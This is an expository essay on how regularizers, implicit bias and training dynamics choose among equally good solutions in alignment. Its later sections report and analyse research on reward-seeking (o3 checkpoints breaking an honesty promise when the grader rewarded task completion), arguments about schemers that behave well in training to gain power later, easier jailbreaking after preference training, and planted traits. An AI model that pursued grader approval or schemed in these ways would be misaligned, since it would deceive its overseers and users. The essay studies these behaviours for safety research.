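# Equally good solutions in AI alignment and the regularizers that choose between them

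## What does it mean for several solutions to be equally good?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Most of its methods are forms of optimisation. A developer writes an objective, which scores how well a candidate solution fits some data or meets some goal, and an algorithm searches for a candidate that scores well. Often many candidates get the same score, so the objective gives no reason to choose one over another, but the algorithm still returns one. Which one it returns can matter a great deal, because candidates that behave the same way on the training data may behave very differently on other inputs.

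Mathematicians, economists, philosophers and statisticians all encountered this problem long before language models existed, and each field has its own terms for it. A very small example illustrates most of the ideas.

### Two weights and one observation

Suppose a model takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It has one training example, in which the input is (2, 1) and the correct output is 10. Training therefore has to find weights a and b such that 2a + b = 10.

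The weights (4, 2) fit the training example exactly, since 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. So do (5, 0), (2, 6) and every other point on the line b = 10 − 2a. For a new input, (0, 1), the output is the second weight, so these three models predict 2, 0 and 6. The training example gives no reason to prefer one of these predictions over the others.

The usual way to choose between equally good solutions is to add a second criterion. Among the weights that fit the data, a developer might choose those with the smallest sum of squares or the smallest sum of absolute values. A developer with an older model whose weights were (0, 5) might choose the ones closest to the old weights.

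| Weights | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (0, 1) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Squared distance from (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 10 | 2 | **20** | 6 | 25 |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 25 | **5** | 50 |
| (2, 6) | 10 | 6 | 40 | 8 | **5** |

Each bold figure is the lowest on the whole line, including the solutions not shown in these three rows. Squaring penalizes one large weight heavily, so the first criterion divides the weight between both inputs. With absolute values, a unit of weight adds the same penalty on either input but produces twice as much output on the first, so all the weight goes there. All three criteria look reasonable, and each leads to a different prediction.

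A *regularizer* is a term or constraint added to an objective to rank solutions by something other than fit. The points on the line form an *equivalence class*, a set of solutions that fit the data or satisfy the objective equally well. The *selection rule* is whatever determines which member of the class we get. It can be a regularizer, but it can also be a random seed, a starting point or a tendency of the training algorithm that nobody wrote into the objective.

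The remaining term, *identifiable*, comes from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, found well over two dozen varieties of identification in that literature. In the basic sense, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, add that some function of the unknowns may be identifiable even when the unknowns themselves are not, provided that it takes the same value at every solution the data allow. Here, examples with the input (2, 1) identify 2a + b but neither a nor b.

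### Ties that data can break and ties that they cannot

Suppose the first number in every input we ever record is exactly twice the second. A new example such as (4, 2) with output 20 then only doubles the old equation, so even infinitely many examples like it would leave the solutions exactly tied. Only a different kind of data or an extra assumption can break the tie.

Suppose instead that the inputs do vary, but the developer has seen only one so far. A second example, (0, 1) with output 2, leaves (4, 2) as the only solution. The earlier solutions were equally good only because the dataset was so small. In this case the regularizer makes up for missing data, and its influence fades as examples arrive.

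Models can also be nearly tied. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose loss (error on the data) lies within a small stated margin of the best. Suppose the input (0, 1) does occur, with output 2, but only once in every thousand cases, and the input is (2, 1) in all the others. Unlimited data would now identify (4, 2) as the best model. But (5, 0) is wrong only on the rare input, where its squared error is 4, so its average squared error is 0.004. With a margin of 0.01, it stays in the Rashomon set however much data we collect, while (2, 6), with an average of 0.016, is excluded. So even when the best model is identifiable, the Rashomon set can be large, and its size depends on the chosen margin. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, argue that loss alone is too narrow a test, and define the set by margins on all the measures a developer uses to accept a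 model.

These situations are hard to tell apart in practice because they all look like two trained models with the same score, but they need different remedies. Collecting more of the same data makes sense when the dataset is small, but it doesn't help with an exact tie. For a near-tie, the useful step is to give more weight to the rare cases.

### When a tie does no harm

All the fitted models predict 20 for the input (4, 2) and 30 for (6, 3). Dufour and Hsiao give the exact condition for such agreement between linear models, which here is that the new input is a multiple of (2, 1). The choice of weights doesn't affect the predictions for these inputs, but it entirely determines the prediction for (0, 1).

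Ambiguity between equally good solutions is harmful if they give different answers to the question being asked, and harmless otherwise. Judging whether it is harmless therefore requires knowing what the solution will be used for. In alignment, the solutions are often reward functions.

A *reward function* gives a number to each situation, action or response, and an agent is trained or assumed to maximise it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally attaches the number to a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. A warehouse robot might get 1 for each parcel delivered and −5 for each collision. The return is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. People find it hard to write down a reward function that encourages the right behaviour in complicated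 real tasks, so researchers try to learn one from data.

A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. For example, doubling every number in the robot's reward function does not change which policies are optimal, so someone who only watches the robot act optimally cannot tell which of the two reward functions it has. Inverse reinforcement learning faces this problem because it infers a reward function from demonstrations.

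In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evidence is people's choices between two behaviours, such as two responses by a language model to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the preferred ones tend to score higher, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 therefore imply that people choose the first response about 88% of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two scorings, and the distinction doesn't matter for picking the better response. But a developer who discards every response scoring below 50 would keep both responses under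 the second scoring and neither under the first.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They treat the data source as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns what the learner would see with infinite data, and the intended use as a function g that takes a reward function and returns, say, an optimal policy. The ambiguity doesn't matter for that use if any two reward functions with the same output under f also have the same output under g. The test also ranks data sources, since one source is more informative than another if it splits the possible reward functions into strictly finer groups.

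Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, think this yes-or-no answer is too coarse, since two reward functions can differ without causing much loss. They define a loss for each use of the reward and ask how large it could be if the true reward were the worst case in the feasible set, their name for all the rewards consistent with the data. Most existing methods, they say, pick an arbitrary reward from that set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much loss the error might cause.

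We can apply their proposal to the two weights. Suppose we know that neither weight is negative. The output for (0, 1) then lies between 0 and 10. Answering 2, which comes from the weights with the smallest sum of squares, could be wrong by 8, and answering 0 could be wrong by 10. Answering 5 could be wrong by at most 5, and no other answer has a smaller maximum error. Choosing 5 for this reason is another selection rule, and a cautious one. It depends on the assumption that neither weight is negative. Without that assumption, the possible error has no limit, and no answer is safest.

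### Ill-posed problems

Mathematicians met the difficulty when inferring causes from effects, such as working out what lies underground from measurements of gravity. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the distinction that the field still uses. He called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly, and ill-posed otherwise. Brown University dates this definition to 1902, while the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* dates it to 1923. Hadamard held that any problem corresponding to something physical or technological must be well-posed, which made ill-posed problems seem hardly worth studying. That view didn't last, because too many practical problems turned out to be ill-posed.

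The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov supplied the standard treatment, notably in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963). Among all the candidates that fit the measurements to within their known error, take the one that minimises some second quantity Ω, for example its size. In practice one minimises the squared misfit plus α times Ω, where α sets the strength of the penalty. For the two weights, with the sum of squares as Ω, that means minimising

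(2a + b − 10)² + α(a² + b²),

and the answer is (2, 1) multiplied by 10/(5 + α). As α shrinks towards zero the weights approach (4, 2), and the penalty does nothing except break the tie. At α = 5 they are (2, 1), and the model outputs 5 where the data say 10. A penalty of real strength thus does two jobs at once, choosing among the solutions that fit and giving up some fit to get a solution it ranks higher.

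As the measurement error shrinks, Tikhonov's regularized solution is guaranteed to approach the true one if the exact equation has a single solution. When there are infinitely many, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines a "normal solution", the one closest to a given element z₀, and the method converges to that. For 2x + y = 10, the normal solution is (4, 2) if z₀ is (0, 0) and (2, 6) if z₀ is (0, 5). Whoever sets up the problem must choose z₀, because no theorem supplies it. Someone must also choose the reference point for the penalties that keep a language model close to the model it started from.

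### Underdetermination and the riddle of grue

Philosophers of science speak of the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill that works like the two-weight equation. Someone spent $10 on oranges at $2 and apples at $1, and we want to know how many of each they bought. The entry separates transient underdetermination, which holds only relative to the evidence at hand, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence could remove. The early twentieth-century French physicist Pierre Duhem raised the problem for theories in physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge.

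Bas van Fraassen's example of the permanent kind is Newton's mechanics. The theory makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at any constant velocity, so no observation could decide between the versions. This is an exact tie in the sense above, and it is harmless for anyone who only wants predictions.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin answered that philosophers overstate the importance of such cases. What counts as observable changes as instruments improve, so two theories that tie today may not tie later. A theory can also draw support from outside its own predictions, for instance if it follows from a broader theory that has independent evidence. The standard rejoinder is that the problem remains as long as a theory ties with some rival at every moment, even if the rival keeps changing. For machine learning, the two replies seem more useful than the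 rejoinder, because a developer can often collect a different kind of data or use knowledge from outside the dataset. A warning in the Stanford entry also applies to machine learning. Showing that evidence does not settle a question does not show what does, and a claim that some particular interest or habit is responsible needs its own evidence.

Choosing the simplest solution doesn't always settle a tie, because which solution is simplest can depend on the language used to describe it. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, shows why. A thing is *grue* if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses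 predict different colors for the first emerald examined after t. "Grue" seems more complicated because we need a date to define it, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green" in the same way. Goodman's answer was that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that we have used it successfully in many past predictions. This describes how people choose but doesn't independently prove that they choose well.

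The two-weight model has its own grue problem. Suppose the second input is a length in metres, and someone re-enters it in half-metres. The training input (2, 1) becomes (2, 2) and the new input (0, 1) becomes (0, 2), although the lengths themselves are the same. The fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares are now (2.5, 2.5), and the prediction for the new input changes from 2 to 5. The sum of absolute values no longer picks out a single solution, since every non-negative pair that adds up to 5 has the same smallest sum. "Prefer small weights" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the units. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) argues more generally that no notion of simplicity is privileged over the rest.

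### The Rashomon effect

In statistics, Breiman (2001) named this idea after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. His simplest example is a regression in which an analyst wants the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and many will typically come within 1% of the lowest error. He gives three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation implies a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

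Breiman saw this as a problem for statisticians who read causes off a fitted model. He also believed that accurate models generally have to be complicated. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts the effect but uses it to argue against that belief. If the set of good models is large enough, it probably contains some simple ones, because simple functions can closely approximate many complicated ones. For some types of model, including small decision trees, researchers can now list and examine the whole Rashomon set, which wasn't possible when Breiman developed his tree-growing method in the 1980s.

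Rudin's argument depends on noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. In her project to predict manhole fires in New York, elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression. She counts image recognition and language among the problems with little noise, where large networks do outperform simpler models and there may not be as many good models. It is therefore risky to assume that her optimism about simple models applies to language models. But human comparisons are noisier than labels on photographs, since people often disagree about which response is better, so training reward models may be more like predicting manhole fires.

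How a developer picks from a Rashomon set matters. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on the subject, sort developers' choices by how much thought goes into them. Adding a penalty to make a model fairer is intentional. Adopting a popular architecture or default setting without checking whether it suits the task is conventional, and it also makes models from different developers alike. The choice of random seed is arbitrary, and its effects appear only after training. They add that few real decisions belong wholly to one type.

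## What decides between solutions when the objective does not?

Developers write some selection rules into the objective. Others come from the training process, for example from the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Both kinds are covered by the term *inductive bias*, which means any tendency of a learning procedure to favour some solutions among those that fit.

### Choices that a developer writes down

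A penalty term is the most explicit way to choose between solutions. A Bayesian prior, which gives each solution a probability before any data arrive, often has the same effect. Choosing the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero is equivalent to adding a penalty on their squares, and a more sharply peaked prior corresponds to a penalty on their absolute values.

When solutions are exactly tied, the influence of a prior doesn't fade as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why with a result from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. With n training examples, the Bayesian preference between two solutions depends mainly on this quantity, where lower is better:

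n × loss + λ log n

Here λ measures how complex a solution is, and it is low if many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5. On this approximation, the simpler, less accurate solution is preferred until n reaches about 4,200, and the complex one is preferred after that. If both solutions instead give identical outputs on all the training data, the loss terms cancel and the simpler one is favored by 5 log n, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for it.

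Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution may be the misaligned one. Their formula describes Bayesian inference, though, and ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable weights. They treat the formula as a guide that has proved useful in experiments.

Developers also choose a model class, the family of models that training can produce. If the two-weight model had to use the same weight for both inputs, only (3.33, 3.33) would fit, and the prediction for (0, 1) would be 3.33. Real architectures seldom rule out solutions this completely, but they make some easier to learn than others. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only small language models' activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal signals. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze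 them, and trained new models from scratch, so only 128 numbers carried over. Tuned curves helped on all seven datasets, but those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code.

The experiment covered more than 6,000 models, none with more than 120 million parameters. It measured how well they predicted text, not how equally good models differ on unfamiliar inputs. So it is good evidence that a small architectural choice affects what a network learns easily, but only indirect evidence about what decides between equally good solutions.

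### Choices hidden in the training algorithm

In the two-weight example, training minimises the squared error (2a + b − 10)². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If e is the current error, 2a + b − 10, the slope is 4e for a and 2e for b. Every update is therefore a multiple of (2, 1), the training input.

That fact determines where training ends. If the weights start at (0, 0), they can only reach points of the form (2t, t), and the only one that fits the data is (4, 2). If they start at (0, 5), they can only reach points of the form (2t, 5 + t), and the only one that fits is (2, 6).

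The calculation includes no penalty, yet the first run returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares and the second returns the solution closest to (0, 5), as if the developer had added those criteria. The direction (2, 1) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so gradient descent goes straight to the nearest point on the line. Researchers call this tendency the *implicit bias* of gradient descent.

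Changing the optimiser changes the answer. Adam, which is very widely used, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's past slopes. Here the slope for a is always twice the slope for b, so the division cancels the difference and both weights move by the same amount. From (0, 0), Adam ends at about (3.33, 3.33). People generally choose Adam because it trains quickly, and would not expect that choice to also determine the prediction for (0, 1).

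The order of the data can matter too. Suppose the developer has both examples from the last section, (2, 1) with output 10 and (0, 1) with output 2, and trains from (0, 0), fitting one example before moving to the other. Starting with (2, 1) gives (4, 2), which already fits both. Starting with (0, 1) gives (0, 2) and then (3.2, 3.6), which no longer fits (0, 1). The difference remains after a single pass, but repeated passes would remove it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study the effect of training history on a larger scale, with over 100 sequences of tasks and over 250 unfamiliar test environments.

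Stopping early is another hidden choice. If we halt gradient descent from (0, 0) when it reaches (2, 1), we get the same weights as Tikhonov's penalty gave at α = 5. In reinforcement learning, when training stops can determine which goal an agent appears to pursue. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to reach a piece of cheese by the shortest path. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later went directly to the cheese. Stopping training in the middle phase would have produced an agent that goes to the top-left region whether or not the cheese is there.

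The best-known result for classification comes from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018). When one straight boundary can separate two classes perfectly, many others usually can too. With the standard logistic loss, making the weights larger always reduces the loss further, so training never reaches a minimum and the weights grow without limit. Their direction still converges, and the boundary approaches the one with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Unlike in the two-weight example, this limit does not depend on the starting point. But convergence is extremely slow, so a real run may stop well before reaching it. The known results for deep networks are weaker.

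Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2019 essay, *Inductive biases stick around*, that inductive biases still matter for large models trained on large datasets. He cited double descent, in which a network's error on new data can fall as the network grows, rise around the size at which it can just fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. Beyond that size the training error is already zero, so further improvement must come from which perfectly fitting solution the algorithm returns. One reader objected that double descent disappears if developers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, as they commonly do. Another pointed out that more data for a model of fixed size does reduce the influence of inductive bias. Both objections limit the argument from double descent, but neither applies when solutions tie exactly on the objective.

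### Models that differ only by a random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its current name in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it yields models that score alike on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. To detect this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. They checked that the ordinary test scores agreed, then ran stress tests of behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

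In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on the same photographs with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On pixelated images, accuracy averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. This spread is more than twenty times as large, which shows that how much accuracy a copy lost on pixelated images depended on its seed.

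In another case they pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. The resulting 100 models performed similarly on the ordinary test but differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. Part of the difference came from the pretraining seed, so a developer who downloads one pretrained model is still affected by the seed someone else used, even after careful fine-tuning.

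Some failures outside the training data have other causes. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with the case of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks carried real information, so the most accurate model had to use them, and retraining would have reproduced the fault. With underspecification, a model with the desired behaviour may score just as well as the others, but nothing in the pipeline favours it. This is more hopeful, because a developer could add the missing requirement without losing accuracy.

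Retraining with new seeds, however, reveals only the differences that the seed produces. If the architecture and optimiser push every run towards the same undesirable solution, the resulting models will all behave alike and the pipeline will look well specified.

Later work has found underspecification in the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about new responses. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, point to a cause in the comparisons. If the preferred responses tend to be both more helpful and more heavily formatted, the reward doesn't show which property earned the preference. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset of preferences, made a model easier to talk into ignoring its safety rules. They also planted traits such as overconfidence by altering the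 data for 5% of prompts. They could largely remove most of these traits, for instance by subtracting a score for the trait from the reward.

### Goals that earn the same reward

Agents with different goals can also do equally well in training. In one experiment, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin lay at the right-hand end of every level. Learning to collect the coin or to run to the right would have worked equally well, and the agent learned to run to the right. Putting coins in other places during training would have broken the tie between these two goals.

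In a harder case, a language model may have learned either to do what its developers intend or to do whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two tendencies produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. More varied training won't necessarily separate them, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high score in every new situation.

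Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested which solution a model had learned by changing what it believed about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference from one copy to the other, the more reward-seeking the model is.

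The two parties must want opposing things. In early trials the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same, so a change in behaviour did not show whom the model was trying to please. The researchers did not just state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

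They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest, but breaking the promise would let it complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
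| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar pattern. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its choices between two other parties changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that later versions were just more responsive to the documents in general.

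The strength of the trend varied between tasks, however, and all of them involved coding. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. The pattern may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in too many ways for this to refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

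Pleasing the grader is only one alternative to the intended goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places it in a larger family of motivations that could all do about equally well in training, and finds no strong reason to single it out.

### What reinforcement learning favours

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought spreads if it causes behaviour that training reinforces, but its chances also depend on how likely it was to begin with. When two patterns earn the same reward, this initial likelihood can decide which one spreads.

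Suppose a model has two strategies that always succeed. At first it uses one on 20% of attempts and the other on 10%, and it fails on the rest. The basic policy-gradient method raises a strategy's score in proportion to how often the model uses it times how far its reward exceeds the average. Since both strategies earn the same reward, the more common one's score rises twice as fast at the start, and its lead then grows. If we follow the equations until the model succeeds on 99% of attempts, it uses the first strategy on about 92% and the second on about 7%. Training has turned a ratio of 2 to 1 into one of 14 to 1 without any difference in reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such effects rich-get-richer dynamics, and treats them as a reason to study a model's alignment before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

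A trait can also spread without helping. Suppose 50 of 100 sampled answers are polite, and 30 of the polite answers are correct, compared with 20 of the others. If training doubles the weight of every correct answer, the polite answers' share of the total weight rises from 50% to 53%, even though training rewarded only correctness. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this process. The change in a trait's average level equals a selection term, which depends on the covariance between the trait and success, plus a transmission term for changes in the trait itself.

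*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model during 20 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The experimenters held the scoring of each feature fixed, which removed the transmission term. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction in which training moved it, but not how far. These correlations can change during training, so measurements taken at the start can forecast only a limited stretch of it.

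Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their Trait Selection Decomposition splits changes in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures. They checked it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

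Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Over 1,000 training steps in a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader wants can each earn reward up to 1,000 times. If we spread the steps evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward only 10 times, but the general habit can still earn it up to 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough diversity lets reward-seeking become dominant even from a very low starting probability.

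If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training is also the usual way to fix narrow mistakes like running to the right. The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, since the versions differed in the amount of training and not in its variety. A genuine desire to help users also works as a strategy across many environments, so diversity alone can't determine which of the two a model learns. This kind of framework can track only traits that someone has thought to define and measure.

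### Does it help to count the solutions?

Without such measurements, some researchers have tried to predict what training will produce by asking how many solutions of each kind there are. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examined the most worrying case, a *schemer*, which is an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well for now, whereas a model that actually wants what its training rewards needs a fairly specific goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so on a strict counting argument we should expect training to find a schemer. Carlsmith relied on a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless we know of something that prevents it.

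Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that by the same reasoning, we should expect neural networks to fail on new data almost always, but they often succeed. Among the functions that fit a training set perfectly, those that give nonsense on new inputs vastly outnumber those that generalise well. Belrose and Pope also objected to treating possible goals as equally likely, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

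Hubinger answered that we should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead of patterns of behaviour. A function that gives arbitrary answers on new inputs takes many details to specify, so few settings produce it, whereas many settings may produce a simple function. On this view, counting explains why networks generalise, and whether it favours schemers depends on how simple scheming is.

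The two-weight example supports part of each position. If neither weight is negative, 80% of the line of solutions gives an output above 2 for the input (0, 1), but gradient descent from (0, 0) gives exactly 2. So Belrose and Pope are right that we learn little from the number of solutions alone. If we instead draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output lies between about 0.25 and 3.75 in 95% of runs. We can predict the result by counting starting points and following each to the solution that training reaches, which is closer to what Hubinger had in mind.

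Nobody can yet do that calculation for a large language model and a trait like scheming. Appealing to simplicity instead runs into the difficulty Goodman raised with "grue", because people mean different things by "simplicity". A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* noted that a function can be smooth without having a short description, and vice versa. A penalty on squared weights makes a network smoother but doesn't shorten its description. Hubinger's argument that training favours networks with internal goals relies on a preference for short descriptions, so it is much weaker if gradient descent favours smoothness instead.

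The loose version of Carlsmith's argument therefore holds up better than the strict one. The existence of many high-scoring schemers is a reason to look for them, but we can't infer from it how likely training is to produce one. We can't infer that from the o3 experiment either, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values reward for itself and one that pursues reward to protect some other aim, and their test cannot distinguish the two.

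## What can behaviour or comparisons reveal about a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples ranging from engineers watching expert helicopter pilots to economists watching workers choose between job offers.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then has the same return and is therefore optimal. The problem is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense because a solution exists but is not unique.

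The zero reward is easy to exclude, but many less obvious solutions remain. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action it never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take, which a reward of zero cannot explain. If the assumption is false, the learner may treat some good actions as bad, but it will not treat a bad action as optimal.

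### Potential shaping

Developers sometimes add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. This can go wrong. A robot that gets a bonus whenever it moves closer to its goal can earn without limit by approaching, backing away and approaching again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form is *potential shaping*:

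R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The discount γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state to the agent's reward and subtracts the potential of the current state.

This is safe because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. When an agent moves from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to its return. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), because discounting multiplies everything on that step by γ. The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. As the agent continues, every later term cancels in the same way or shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

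A small example shows how different two such reward functions can look. An agent is in state A or state B, and it can stay or switch at each step. It earns 1 for each step it begins in B, and the discount factor is 0.9. We apply a potential of 10 on B and 0 on A.

| | Move in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Move in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

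Moving from A, for instance, now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and staying in B earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The returns from A are unchanged, even for policies that are not optimal.

| Policy, starting in A | Return with original rewards | Return with shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Move to B and stay there | 9 | 9 |
| Move at every step | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the best policy earns nothing on the first step and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9. With the shaped rewards, it earns 9 on the first step and nothing afterwards. For an agent that starts in B, every return falls by 10, so staying in B is still best.

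### Changing what the actions do

Suppose someone rewires the controls in A, so that "move" now leaves the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B. An agent that learns the new controls and maximises the original rewards will choose "stay", reach B and get a return of 9. But the shaped rewards still give 9 for choosing "move" in A. An agent that maximises them will choose "move" at every step, for a shaped return of 90, and never reach B, so its true return is 0. An agent that starts in B would even leave for A, losing 9 once to gain 9 at every later step.

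However long we watched the agent before the change, we could not have learned which set of rewards was the true one. The reward of 9 for "move" was appropriate only because moving led to B. Kang's formula for the shaped reward of a state and action makes this dependence explicit by including the probabilities of the next states. If we had instead given the reward of 9 for any step from A to B, the agent would still go to B after the rewiring.

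Changing the discount can cause the same failure even if the controls stay the same. With a potential of 20 on B, the four rewards in the table become 18, 0, −1 and −19. At a discount of 0.9, the agent still does best by moving to B and staying there, because it gains 18 and then loses a total of 9. At 0.99, the later losses total 99, so the agent stays in A and misses a true return of 99.

### Matching the data to the use

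Under Skalse and colleagues' test, a data source is sufficient for a use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in that use. The *ambiguity tolerance* of a use is how far the reward function can vary without changing the result.

In the example, watching the agent use the old controls is enough to choose a policy for those controls, but not for the new ones. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because anything we compute from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

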